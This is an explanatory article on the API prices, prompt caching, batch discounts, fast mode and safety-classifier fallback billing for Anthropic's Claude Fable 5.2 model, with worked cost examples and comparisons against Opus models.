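# Claude Fable 5.2: prices, fast mode and where the model can be used

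## What Anthropic released and how models are billed

Claude Fable 5.2 is a large language model, a program that takes in text and images and writes text in reply. The American AI company Anthropic released it on November 9, 2026, together with Claude Mythos 5.2, a version for vetted organizations. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Tokens are the units of text, often pieces of words, that a model reads and writes. An optional fast mode runs the same model but generates text faster, and costs $16 and $80. At standard speed, the two models generate output up to 30% faster than Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Fable 5.1 had been released about ten weeks earlier, on September 1, 2026, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*.

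These prices apply to developers whose software sends requests to the model through an API (application programming interface). Developers pay for what they use, while people who chat with Claude in Anthropic's own apps mostly pay a monthly subscription.

### One model under two names

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic first released a model this way on June 9, 2026, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that a model this skilled at cybersecurity could help someone cause serious damage, so Fable, the public version, needs filters that Mythos, the version for trusted defenders, can do without. When the filters on Fable 5 caught a query, a weaker model answered it. This happened on average in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic had tuned the filters conservatively and admitted that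 they caught some harmless queries.

Fable 5.2 is likewise generally available, with strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, most Claude applications pass flagged cybersecurity queries to an older model, Opus 4.8, and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. Developers who use the API have to set up this fallback themselves. The safeguards affect what a team in either field gets for its money, because some answers will come from a less capable model than the one it chose.

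Organizations with legitimate work in these fields can apply for Mythos 5.2, security teams through the Cyber Verification Program and biomedical researchers through the Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* names these two programs and is the better source for applicants. VentureBeat's launch-day report, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026), instead names Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic first deployed Mythos 5.

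Organizations that qualify for Mythos 5.2 pay the same standard and fast-mode prices as for Fable 5.2. Outside the sensitive fields, they also gain little in ability by choosing Mythos. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%. Anthropic attributes such gaps to tasks where Fable's safeguards step in. By default, Anthropic keeps prompts and responses from both models for 30 days for safety monitoring, which matters to some corporate buyers. Some customers who already have an agreement that Anthropic stores nothing can keep that agreement for now.

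### Tokens, input and output

Charges for Fable 5.2 are based on the number of input and output tokens. Input tokens are everything the developer's software sends to the model, including instructions, documents, images and descriptions of any tools the model may use. Output tokens are everything the model generates.

Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages of text, or some 400 tokens a page. *Pricing*, the rate card in Anthropic's developer documentation, gives typical figures for other material. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens, which cost 2 cents as input to Fable 5.2, excluding any charge for output. A long page of technical documentation is about 25,000 tokens, or 20 cents of input, and a research paper in PDF form is about 125,000 tokens, or $1.

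Output costs five times as much per token as input, and it usually includes text the reader doesn't see. Fable 5.2 generates reasoning before it answers, which Anthropic calls thinking and bills as output. Thinking is always on, and its length adapts to the task, so a two-sentence answer to a hard question can cost far more than its length suggests.

At list price, the published price before discounts and surcharges, the cost of a request is

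cost = (input tokens × $8 + output tokens × $40) ÷ 1,000,000

A request with 10,000 input tokens (roughly a 25-page document and a question about it) and 2,000 output tokens (thinking and answer) costs $0.16. The input and output cost $0.08 each, because an output token costs five times as much as an input token.

The number of output tokens a request takes depends partly on its effort level, which can be low, medium, high, xhigh or max. Anthropic's *Effort* describes this setting as a control on how many tokens the model uses, with high as the default for Fable 5.2. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* (2026), a guide for programmers, Lydia Hallie of Anthropic explains that effort affects how long the model thinks, how many files it reads, how many tools it uses and how many steps it takes before it checks back with the user.

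Fable 5.2 has a context window of 1 million tokens, about 2,500 pages at the same conversion rate. The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself. A single response can be at most 128,000 tokens long. A request that filled the window, with 872,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output, would cost about $12.10 at list price ($6.98 for the input and $5.12 for the output). Anthropic charges the same rates per token for long prompts as for short ones on this model.

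Still, filling the context window is seldom a good idea. Anthropic warns in *Context windows* that accuracy and recall decline as the token count grows, an effect called "context rot". Trimming a prompt to what the task needs may improve the answer as well as reduce the bill.

### Why agents pay for the same text many times

Much of the work that Anthropic recommends Fable for takes more than one request and is done by agents, programs in which a model works through a long task largely by itself. A coding agent might open a file, run a test, read the result and then decide what to change, with a separate call to the model for each step.

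The model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's software has to resend the original instructions, all earlier replies and all tool results so far with every call. Anthropic describes the same pattern for ordinary conversations, where each turn's input is the full history plus the newest message. On Fable 5.2, the history includes earlier thinking by default. The developer pays for a thinking token once as output, when the model generates it, and again as input on every later call that includes it.

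Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and code. In each call the model generates 2,000 tokens of output and a tool then returns 3,000 tokens of results, so the history grows by 5,000 tokens per call. The first call sends 10,000 input tokens, the second 15,000 and the twentieth 105,000. Over the 20 calls the agent sends 1,150,000 input tokens, of which only 105,000 are new. At list price the input costs $9.20 and the 40,000 tokens of output cost $1.60.

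With a starting prompt of *s* tokens and growth of *g* tokens per call, the total input over *n* calls is

*ns* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows with the square of the number of calls, so in a long run it becomes much larger than the first. Doubling the calls in this example from 20 to 40 would bring the input to 4.3 million tokens, at a cost of $34.40, nearly four times as much. Small fixed items also add up. By the counts in Anthropic's rate card, the definitions of two common programming tools, one for running commands and one for editing text, total about 1,300 tokens, which adds about a cent to every call.

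Prompt caching removes most of this expense. Anthropic's servers store the part of a prompt they have already processed and reuse it for later requests that begin with the same text. A cache read on Fable 5.2 costs $0.20 per million tokens, against $8 for fresh input. The 1,045,000 repeated tokens in the 20-call example would cost about 21 cents as cache reads instead of $8.36, although storing text for reuse costs somewhat more than sending it once. Caching makes no difference for a single question about a single document, but for an agent it can affect the total cost more than the list price does.

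Caching changes what a developer pays for old text, but that text still takes up room in the context window. When a run approaches the window's limit, Anthropic's compaction feature, offered in a test version, replaces the earlier part of the history with a summary so the run can continue. The shorter history also makes each later call cheaper.

### Fable's place among the Claude models

Anthropic's current range has three models below Fable 5.2: Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. *Models overview* lists the same 1-million-token window and 128,000-token output limit for all four, so buyers choose between them on ability, speed and price. The last column of the table shows the cost of the request of 10,000 input and 2,000 output tokens at each model's list price.

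| Model | Suggested use | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Default effort | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | Demanding reasoning, long agent tasks | $8 | $40 | high | $0.16 |
| Opus 5.5 | Long-running coding and knowledge work | $4 | $20 | medium | $0.08 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Work that needs both speed and ability | $2 | $10 | high | $0.04 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Simple tasks in high volume, such as sorting or extracting text | $0.10 | $0.50 | medium | $0.002 |

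Haiku is the only model in the range whose rates depend on prompt length. They rise to $0.50 and $2.50 for prompts above 100,000 tokens. The comparison also assumes that every model uses the same number of tokens, which is not true in practice. Franzen points out that a model with a lower price per token can still cost more on a hard task.

For most everyday coding and knowledge work, Anthropic recommends starting with Opus 5.5, which costs half as much as Fable. Its developer documentation suggests moving up to Fable if the task calls for demanding reasoning or a long stretch of independent work, or if Opus 5.5's results still fall short at a higher effort level.

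The company's own test results fit that advice. On AA-Briefcase, a test of knowledge work, Opus 5.5 ranks slightly ahead of Fable in head-to-head comparisons, with 1,800 points to 1,785, though Fable meets more of the test's written requirements. Fable leads by 49.1% to 45.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether AI-written code is good enough to merge into a real project. Its lead is much wider on the Remote Labor Index, another test of knowledge work, at 41.3% to 21.3%, and on a simulated robotics test, at 64.9% to 39.4%. Whether Fable is worth double the price per token depends heavily on the job.

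In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026), a review published a week after the release, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz divides work between the models in much the same way. Mowshowitz keeps Opus 5.5 as the default, uses Fable for difficult, complex or long tasks, and finds Opus outright better for editing. The review also relays more detailed advice from Anthropic's developer blog, which recommends running most tasks on Opus 5.5 at medium effort, using Sonnet for well-defined everyday work and Haiku for the simplest, and considering a bigger model before turning a smaller one up to max effort.

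Mowshowitz thinks this is sensible for anyone who will use a lot of tokens, but otherwise cares more about not having to think hard about models and effort levels. The example request costs 8 cents more on Fable than on Opus, which is hardly worth a minute's thought, but a company that sends a million such requests would pay $80,000 more.

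## The list price and the 20% cut

Besides the $8 and $40 in its announcement, Anthropic has separate prices for text that a developer stores and reuses, and for requests that can wait. The table shows the main prices, in dollars per million tokens, for Fable 5.2, its predecessor Fable 5.1, and Opus 5.5, the cheaper model that Anthropic recommends for most work.

| | Fable 5.2 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5.5 |
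|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $8 | $10 | $4 |
| Output | $40 | $50 | $20 |
| 5-minute cache write | $10 | $12.50 | $5 |
| 1-hour cache write | $16 | $20 | $8 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
| Batch input | $4 | $5 | $2 |
| Batch output | $20 | $25 | $10 |

A cache write stores a processed prompt on Anthropic's servers for five minutes or an hour, and a cache read reuses it. The batch lines show prices for the Batch API, which processes large numbers of requests with a delay and charges half the list price. The figures for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 come from Anthropic's current rate card, and those for Fable 5.1 come from its *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a price list that took effect on August 31.

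Every Fable price in the table fell by exactly 20% between 5.1 and 5.2, including cache reads, which went from $0.25 to $0.20. The same token counts therefore cost 20% less whatever the mix, whether for a chatbot that mostly writes or an agent that mostly rereads its own history. However, a new model may well use more or fewer tokens on the same job.

Every Opus 5.5 price is half the Fable 5.2 price, except for cache reads. Those cost the same on both models, which matters a good deal for agents.

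Anthropic says volume discounts on the prices in the table might be available to high-volume users. It treats promotional prices as separate from the list price.

### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5.2

The first model in this class was Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 followed on June 9 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Anthropic described that as less than half the price of Mythos Preview, which must therefore have cost more than $20 for input and $100 for output. The company expected existing users to find Mythos 5 comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases, so for them the June launch was a larger price cut than the one in November.

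Cache reads on Fable 5 cost $1 per million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*. That was a tenth of the input price, the usual ratio for Claude models. When Fable 5.1 came out on September 1, Anthropic kept the input and output prices the same and cut the price of cache reads by 75%, to $0.25. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* noted that this should make long-running agents cheaper to operate.

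How much a customer saved depended on how much of the bill was for cache reads, the charge for rereading old text. The total fell by 37.5% if cache reads made up half the bill and by 7.5% if they made up a tenth. A customer who never reused a prompt saved nothing in September.

The November cut also applied to those customers. With both changes, the prices of input, output and cache writes fell by 20% between June and November, and the price of cache reads fell by 80%.

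Anthropic announced the November cut alongside faster output, but gives no reason for it in the announcement's introduction or on the Fable 5.2 product page. In *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, a report for Fortune, Forlini (2026) suggests competition as an explanation. Forlini writes that professionals seem quick to switch models over cost, and that lower prices had let OpenAI's coding product Codex gain ground on Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic's revenue growth had also slowed in the third quarter, shortly before a planned stock market listing. Axios had already interpreted the September release as an effort to retain customers. Both interpretations are plausible, but they are the journalists' own.

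### How the multipliers stack

A developer can work out almost any price on the card from the two base rates, $8 for input and $40 for output. Anthropic applies its discounts and surcharges as multipliers, and they stack:

price = base rate × cache multiplier × 0.5 for batch × 1.1 for US-only processing

Any factor that doesn't apply is left out. The cache multipliers, which apply only to input, are 1.25 for a 5-minute write, 2 for a 1-hour write and 0.025 for a read. In the August price list, a Fable 5.1 cache read in a US-only batch cost $0.1375, which is $10 × 0.025 × 0.5 × 1.1. The same calculation for Fable 5.2 gives $0.11. Fast mode doubles the base rates before the other multipliers apply, and it doesn't work with the Batch API.

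**Caching.** Storing text costs more than sending it, so caching saves money only if the text is reused before the cache expires. Sending a million tokens to Fable 5.2 twice costs $16 without caching. With a 5-minute cache, the write costs $10 and the read $0.20, for a total of $10.20. With a 1-hour cache, the total is $16.20, slightly more than without caching, and the saving starts with the second read. This matches Anthropic's rule of thumb that a 5-minute write breaks even after one read and a 1-hour write after two.

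The 1-hour cache makes sense for work with pauses in it. Suppose an agent has built up a history of 300,000 tokens and then waits 20 minutes for a person to approve its plan. A 5-minute cache will have expired by then, so the developer, who already paid $3 to store the history, pays another $3 to store it again. A 1-hour cache would have cost $4.80 to write and 6 cents to read after the pause.

This kind of lapse is now relatively more expensive. On Fable 5, writing a token to the 5-minute cache cost 12.5 times as much as reading it. On Fable 5.2 it costs 50 times as much, because Anthropic cut the price of reads much more than the price of writes.

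The Batch API halves both input and output prices. It suits work such as summarizing an archive, where nobody is waiting for any single answer. Ten thousand requests with 10,000 input and 2,000 output tokens each would cost $1,600 at list price and $800 as a batch. Batching is less useful for agents, since each call depends on the result of the one before. The discount is not available in Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent and its working session.

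**US-only processing.** By default, Anthropic may process a request in any region. Customers can restrict processing to the United States with one setting, but they then pay 10% more for every type of token, including cache reads. Fable 5.2 then costs $8.80 for input and $44 for output, which is still 12% less than Fable 5.1 cost without the restriction. Cloud companies that run Claude themselves set their own regional prices.

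Long prompts have the same per-token price as short ones, and the caching and batch discounts apply across the whole context window. A 900,000-token prompt to Fable 5.2 costs $7.20 as uncached input, or 18 cents if all of it is already in the cache.

A few charges don't depend on tokens. Web searches cost $10 per 1,000, and the text they return also counts as input, both when it arrives and on later turns of the conversation. Running code in Anthropic's hosted environment is free when the request also includes recent versions of the web search or web fetch tools. Otherwise, each organization gets 1,550 free hours a month and then pays 5 cents an hour per container. Managed Agents adds 8 cents for each hour a session is running, which excludes time spent waiting for a person's reply. These charges are mostly small next to Fable's token prices, but they can be noticeable for an agent that runs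 hundreds of searches.

### One agent job at four sets of prices

An example agent run can illustrate the effect of the two price cuts. Suppose the run uses 10 million tokens of cache reads, 500,000 tokens of 5-minute cache writes and 100,000 tokens of output. A run would use roughly this many tokens if it made about 41 calls and each added about 12,200 tokens to the history. The history would end at about 500,000 tokens, half of Fable's context window.

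| Model | Cache reads | Cache writes | Output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $10.00 | $6.25 | $5.00 | $21.25 |
| Fable 5.1 | $2.50 | $6.25 | $5.00 | $13.75 |
| Fable 5.2 | $2.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 | $11.00 |
| Opus 5.5 | $2.00 | $2.50 | $2.00 | $6.50 |

The September change cut the price of this job by $7.50, or 35%, and the November change cut it by another $2.75. The job now costs 48% less than in June, although list prices fell by only 20%. Without any caching, it would cost $88 on Fable 5.2, eight times as much.

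Cache reads fell from 47% of the bill on Fable 5 to 18% on Fable 5.2, going from the largest item to the smallest, even though they still account for more than nine tenths of the tokens. To cut this bill further, a developer would now do better to reduce how much new text the agent takes in and how much it writes. Trimming a tool's output before it enters the history saves $10 per million tokens at the cache write, plus 20 cents per million for every later call that would have reread it.

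Moving the job from Fable 5.2 to Opus 5.5 saves $4.50, or 41%. Opus costs half as much for input, output and cache writes, so the $9 spent on them falls to $4.50. The $2 for cache reads doesn't change, because Anthropic charges 2.5% of the $8 input price for a cache read on Fable and 5% of the $4 input price on Opus, which is 20 cents in both cases.

Opus's cost advantage shrinks as an agent rereads more. With 50 million tokens of cache reads and everything else unchanged, the job would cost $19 on Fable 5.2 and $14.50 on Opus 5.5, a saving of 24%. These comparisons assume that both models use the same number of tokens.

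### When a safeguard passes the request to Opus

When Fable's safety filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, block a request, Opus 4.8 may answer instead if the request is about cybersecurity, or Opus 5 if it is about biology. Anthropic bills the answer at that model's rates. Both models cost $5 for input and $25 for output in the August price list, compared with $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2.

In Claude's own apps, the switch is automatic unless the user turns it off. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, the conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. Anthropic also warns that the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

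On the API, unless the developer has set up a fallback, a blocked request comes back as an ordinary successful response, marked as a refusal and often empty. Software that watches only for errors won't notice it. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide written for Fable 5.1 and other recent models, gives developers three ways to get an answer from another model:

- **On Anthropic's servers.** The developer sets a parameter called `fallbacks` to `"default"`, and the API retries the request on the model that Anthropic recommends for that type of refusal. The developer can instead list up to three permitted models. The feature is in a test version and works on the Claude API and on the Google Cloud service that Anthropic manages.
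- **In the developer's software.** Anthropic's programming kits include a component that retries refused requests on a list of models the developer chooses. It works on any platform.
- **By hand.** The developer writes code that detects the refusal and sends the request again to another model.

In June, according to Anthropic's *fable 5 fallback billing guide*, automatic fallback ran only from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. By the fall, Opus 5 was also a permitted target.

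The customer may also have to pay for the blocked attempt, depending on when the block came and what triggered it. If Fable had already begun to write, Anthropic charges for the input and the output so far. If it had written nothing, a cybersecurity refusal is free, but a biology refusal is charged at the usual price for the input. Anthropic also charges for early refusals of requests that could help build competing AI models and requests for the model's internal reasoning. It charges for these early refusals to disrupt attempts to get around its safeguards at scale, and says these are the categories where it measured few false alarms as of September 2026.

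The next table applies these rules to a request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens, at Fable 5.2's prices and without caching. It assumes that the rules for Fable 5.1 also apply to Fable 5.2, that Opus needs the same number of tokens, and that Opus starts its answer from scratch.

| What happens | Fable charge | Opus charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable answers | $0.16 | none | $0.16 |
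| Cybersecurity block before any output | none | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Biology block before any output | $0.08 | $0.10 | $0.18 |
| Block after 1,000 output tokens | $0.12 | $0.10 | $0.22 |

A biologist can therefore pay more for a weaker model's answer than Fable's would have cost. How much this matters depends on how often the classifiers intervene, and Anthropic has been loosening them. Axios reported that Fable 5.1 would have 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions and, for some users, roughly 60% fewer per session on cybersecurity.

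Refusals over internal reasoning are easier to avoid. They usually come from prompts that tell the model to write out its thinking, such as in a "reasoning" field of a structured answer. Anthropic doesn't recommend a fallback model for these refusals and advises developers to change the prompt instead.

Switching models in the middle of a long conversation also adds cost, because each model has its own cache. A history of 200,000 tokens that Fable could reread for 4 cents would cost $1.25 to write into Opus 5's cache. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* describes a refund that removes most of this expense by billing the retry as though the conversation had been on Opus all along. At Opus 5's rate of $0.50 per million tokens for cache reads, the history would then cost 10 cents. Both automatic methods apply the credit, but a developer who writes the retry by hand has to return a token (a code, not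 a unit of text) within five minutes and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. Refusals in the Batch API earn no credit, and server-side fallback isn't available there, so the developer has to collect and resubmit the refused items.

After a server-side fallback, the API usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to Opus for about an hour. The customer avoids paying for repeated blocked attempts, but a single flagged message can move the rest of an agent's run to the weaker model.

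Switching from Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 may save very little money, because cache reads cost two and a half times as much on those models. Neither has had the cut that Fable received in September. The agent job above would cost about $10.63 on Opus 5, 37 cents less than on Fable. With the same writes and output but more than 11.25 million tokens of cache reads, the job would cost more on Opus 5 than on Fable.

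The main token counts in a response cover only the attempt that produced the answer, so developers who track their own spending also need `usage.iterations`, which lists each attempt with its model and tokens. When agents call other agents, the fallback setting doesn't carry over to model calls made while a tool is running, so each of those calls needs its own setting.

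## Fast mode: up to 2.5 times the speed at double the price

Fable 5.2's fast mode produces up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second at double the list price. It mostly suits work where a person is waiting for the model.

### What gets faster and what doesn't

The time a request takes is roughly

time = wait for the first token + output tokens ÷ output speed

Anthropic's *快速模式*, the Chinese version of its developer documentation on fast mode, states that the benefit is in output tokens per second, not in the time to the first token. A request with a long document and a brief answer therefore gains little speed, even though its input also costs twice as much.

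Fable often thinks before it replies, which delays the first token of its answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, reports a wait of about 232 seconds for that token at max effort. Fast mode should shorten the time spent thinking, because thinking tokens are output tokens. If nearly all of the 232 seconds went on thinking, the full 2.5-times speed-up would cut the wait to about 93 seconds.

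Anthropic says fast mode doesn't change the model's intelligence or capabilities. An older English version of Anthropic's *Fast mode* documentation adds that the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, are the same.

Anthropic describes the serving method only as "a faster inference configuration", meaning a different way of running the model that prioritizes speed over cost efficiency. Vercel, which resells access to Claude, says the Opus 5 version allocates more compute to each request. That may be right, but Anthropic's description doesn't confirm it.

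The caching multipliers apply on top of the doubled base rates, which gives these prices per million tokens:

| | Fable 5.2, standard | Fable 5.2, fast | Opus 5.5, fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $8 | $16 | $8 |
| Output | $40 | $80 | $40 |
| 5-minute cache write | $10 | $20 | $10 |
| 1-hour cache write | $16 | $32 | $16 |
| Cache read | $0.20 | $0.40 | $0.40 |

Restricting processing to the United States adds the usual 10%, for $17.60 and $88 on Fable.

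Opus 5.5 in fast mode costs the same as Fable 5.2 at standard speed, except for cache reads, which cost more. A developer with a budget for Fable can therefore choose between the stronger model and a faster one. Opus in fast mode costs more for an agent that rereads a long history. The agent job that costs $11 on Fable at standard speed would cost $13 on Opus in fast mode, if both models used the same number of tokens.

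### A fast request, step by step

On Anthropic's own API, developers request fast mode by adding `speed: "fast"` to a call. Fable 5.2 fast mode requires no special access or test-version header. Organizations on Anthropic's three standard API usage tiers (Start, Build and Scale) have a fast-mode allowance by default. Those on the free evaluation tier need to move up to one of these tiers first.

Fast requests have a separate rate limit from standard-speed requests. The limit covers input and output tokens per minute, and each response's headers show the allowance, how much is left and when it resets.

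A request that exceeds the limit fails with error 429, the web's standard code for too many requests. The response includes a `retry-after` header with the time to wait before retrying. A request can also fail with error 529 if Anthropic has no fast-mode capacity.

After a 429 error, Anthropic's programming kits automatically wait for the stated time and try again, up to twice by default. Anthropic refills the allowance continuously instead of once a minute, so the wait is typically short.

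Developers who would rather switch to the slower speed than wait for automatic retries can set `max_retries` to 0 on the fast request. Their software then has to catch the error and resend the request without the speed setting. This also turns off retries for unrelated faults, such as an overloaded server, so Anthropic's sample code adds those back separately.

In a successful response, the field `usage.speed` is either `"fast"` or `"standard"`. On Fable 5.2, a successful fast request always returns `"fast"`, because the API returns an error when it can't provide that speed. Opus 4.6 no longer has fast mode, but with the old test-version header it still accepts the setting, runs at standard speed and returns `"standard"`.

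### The /fast command in Claude Code

In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users turn fast mode on and off by typing `/fast`. A small lightning icon next to the prompt shows that it is on. The extension for the code editor VS Code also has a menu command for turning fast mode on and off. Using fast mode with Fable 5.2 requires Claude Code version 2.1.321 or later, according to Anthropic's documentation.

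On Anthropic's API, `/fast` switches the session to Opus if the current model has no fast mode, as with Sonnet or Haiku. To use Fable in fast mode, the user should select Fable 5.2 before running `/fast`. Fable also needs its own opt-in, so a user who turned fast mode on with Opus and then switches to Fable returns to standard speed. This prevents an accidental move to the higher Fable rates.

If the user runs `/fast` while a supported model is working, the change takes effect on the next turn. When requests exceed the fast mode rate limit, the API stops with an error, but Claude Code continues at standard speed and price, turns the icon gray, and resumes fast mode after a cooldown.

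Subscribers always pay for fast mode with usage credits (pay-as-you-go money beyond what their plan includes), even if they have unused allowance on the plan. If the credits run out during a session, Claude Code retries the rejected request at standard speed and, in an interactive session, turns fast mode off.

On the individual plans (Pro, Max and Ultra), the account page includes fast mode in the month's total for usage credits but doesn't show it separately. Organizations that pay through the Claude Console, Anthropic's site for API customers, can group their usage by speed.

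Fast mode is off on Team and Enterprise plans until an account owner enables it. Administrators can also set `fastModePerSessionOptIn` to `true`, so every session starts at standard speed. Anthropic suggests this for organizations whose users run several sessions at once, where leaving fast mode on by mistake could multiply the bill.

Fast mode can also look unavailable when a corporate network blocks Claude Code's availability check. The check goes directly to Anthropic's servers, even when the company routes its model requests through a gateway. An administrator can allow the connection or set `CLAUDE_CODE_SKIP_FAST_MODE_NETWORK_ERRORS=1`.

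### How fast Fable 5.2 runs

Artificial Analysis reports that Fable 5.2 outputs 103 tokens per second at standard speed and max effort. On November 10, the day after the release, the software directory TrustList reported Artificial Analysis's figure as 98. Small differences like this are normal for a live service. The calculations below use the lower figure.

Both readings are well above the 62.2 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis lists for the previous model, Fable 5.1. They would make Fable 5.2 between 58% and 66% faster. Anthropic claimed only "up to 30%", or about 81 tokens per second from the same starting point. The comparison is rough, because the Fable 5.1 figure summarizes a release with five effort variants and was measured at a different time. It supports the claim that Fable 5.2 is faster, but it isn't enough to expect a 60% improvement on every job.

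Independent speed figures for fast mode are scarce. On November 10, the price tracker ModelIndex listed the fast version in *Claude Fable 5.2 API Pricing & Speed* but gave no speed for it. AutoKaam's *Claude Code Fast Mode On Opus 4.7* reports that fast mode raised an older model's speed from roughly 60 to 220 tokens per second, based on one person's use over three weeks. That is about 3.7 times as fast, well above Anthropic's stated maximum of 2.5, so it is weak evidence of the speed Fable users will get.

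Fast mode is at most 2.5 times as fast as standard mode. Developers can measure their own speed by dividing the output tokens in a long response by the time between its first and last token, once with fast mode on and once with it off.

Artificial Analysis measured 44.1 minutes of model time per task for Fable at max effort, against a median of 12.9 minutes for comparable models. Even if fast mode made all of that work 2.5 times faster, each task would still take 17.6 minutes of model time, longer than the median.

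A lower effort level also saves time and, unlike fast mode, reduces the bill, but it may produce a worse result on a hard task. Anthropic suggests combining fast mode with lower effort when a task is straightforward and speed matters most.

### What an hour saved costs

Suppose Fable generates 50,000 output tokens while a programmer waits. This takes about eight and a half minutes at 98 tokens per second, and about three and a half minutes at fast mode's top speed of 245 tokens per second. The output costs $4 instead of $2, so the programmer saves about five minutes for an extra $2, or about $24 per hour saved.

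The cost per hour saved doesn't depend on the number of tokens, because the extra charge and the time saved grow together. It does depend on the speed-up the programmer really gets:

| Actual speed-up | Time for 50,000 tokens | Time saved | Extra output cost per hour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 204 seconds | 306 seconds | $24 |
| 2 times | 255 seconds | 255 seconds | $28 |
| 1.5 times | 340 seconds | 170 seconds | $42 |

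Mowshowitz calls doubling the price for 2.5 times the speed "a remarkably good deal". That seems right if we count only output charges and the user is a professional who would otherwise sit idle. Fast mode can be an even better deal on a slower, cheaper model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists Opus 5's speed as 52.8 tokens per second. At that speed, each hour saved would add about $8 in output charges.

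Fast mode is less attractive once input is counted. The example request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 32 cents in fast mode instead of 16, and saves about 12 seconds. The extra 16 cents works out to $47 per hour saved, twice as much as for output alone.

Each hour saved costs even more for agents with long histories. The $11 agent job generates 100,000 output tokens, so fast mode would shorten it by about 10 minutes at most. The job's price would rise by $11, or about $65 per hour saved, because cache reads and writes also double in price.

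At standard speed, a subscriber with allowance left on the plan pays nothing extra for the 50,000 tokens. In fast mode, the same tokens cost the full $4 in usage credits, which works out to $47 per hour saved, before any charge for input.

Fast mode is also worth paying for only if somebody can use the time it saves. Anthropic recommends it for rapid changes to code, live debugging and urgent deadlines. It recommends standard speed for long independent tasks and for automated pipelines that build and test software. If an agent works overnight, the customer probably gains nothing by paying double for it to finish at three in the morning instead of six.

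### Why a whole session speeds up less

Fast mode speeds up text generation but not the rest of a coding session, when the agent runs tests, waits for tools and processes its input, and the programmer reads the results.

If generation takes up a fraction *f* of the session and becomes *k* times as fast, the whole session becomes

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f* ÷ *k*)

times as fast. Programmers know this formula as Amdahl's law. With generation at 60% of the time and a speed-up of 2.5, the result is 1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.24), or about 1.56. An hour-long session would take a little over 38 minutes.

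The gain depends on how much of the time is spent generating text. A session that is 90% generation, such as writing a long report, could run 2.17 times as fast. An agent that spends most of its time waiting for a slow test suite and only 30% generating text could run at most 1.22 times as fast. Speeding up the test suite may then be a better investment than fast mode.

### The cost of switching partway

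Fast mode and standard speed use separate caches. When a user turns on fast mode in the middle of a conversation, Anthropic's servers can't reuse the history they stored at standard speed, so the user pays the full fast-mode price to have all of it read again.

For a conversation of 400,000 tokens, that comes to $6.40. At standard speed, rereading the same history from the cache on the next call would have cost 8 cents. Storing the history in the fast cache for later calls, at the 5-minute write price, would raise the $6.40 to $8.

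This charge can be larger than all the other extra costs combined. If the programmer switches at that point and then generates 50,000 output tokens, the extra cost is $8.32 instead of $2, or about $98 per hour saved, not counting the additional charge for storing the history.

Anthropic advises users to turn fast mode on at the start of a session, when there is little history to read. This makes sense for a session that will need the speed throughout, but it doubles the price of any work that isn't urgent. Running the whole $11 agent job in fast mode adds $11. Switching to fast mode only at the end would cost $8 to read the job's 500,000-token history as fresh input.

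Shortening the history first makes a late switch to fast mode cheaper. If compaction reduced 400,000 tokens to a 20,000-token summary, reading the summary at the fast price would cost 32 cents, plus the cost of producing it. The agent would lose some detail.

Because the caches are separate, the automatic retry is usually the better choice after a 429 error in a long conversation. If the 400,000 tokens are in the fast cache when the request hits the rate limit, waiting and retrying costs 16 cents in cache reads, while falling back to standard speed costs $3.20 in fresh input, unless the standard cache still holds the history.

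Claude Code's automatic fallback can cause the same expense without the user typing anything. A conversation of this length could cost $3.20 to reread when it drops to standard speed and up to $6.40 when fast mode resumes. Subscribers pay the second charge from usage credits. Anyone who sees the gray icon late in a long session may want to run `/fast` to stay at standard speed.

### How the premium fell

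Anthropic introduced fast mode in February 2026 as a research preview for Opus 4.6, according to the blog post *Claude Opus 4.6 Fast Mode* (2026). API users had to join a waitlist for access. Fast mode cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens on Opus 4.6 and its successor Opus 4.7, six times the standard price.

With Opus 4.8, Anthropic cut the fast price to $10 and $50, double the standard price. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, an earlier version of the Claude Code documentation, lists the old and new prices. *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* quotes the launch post as calling this "three times cheaper". The premium over standard speed fell by a larger proportion, from $125 to $25 per million output tokens, while the advertised speed-up stayed at 2.5 times.

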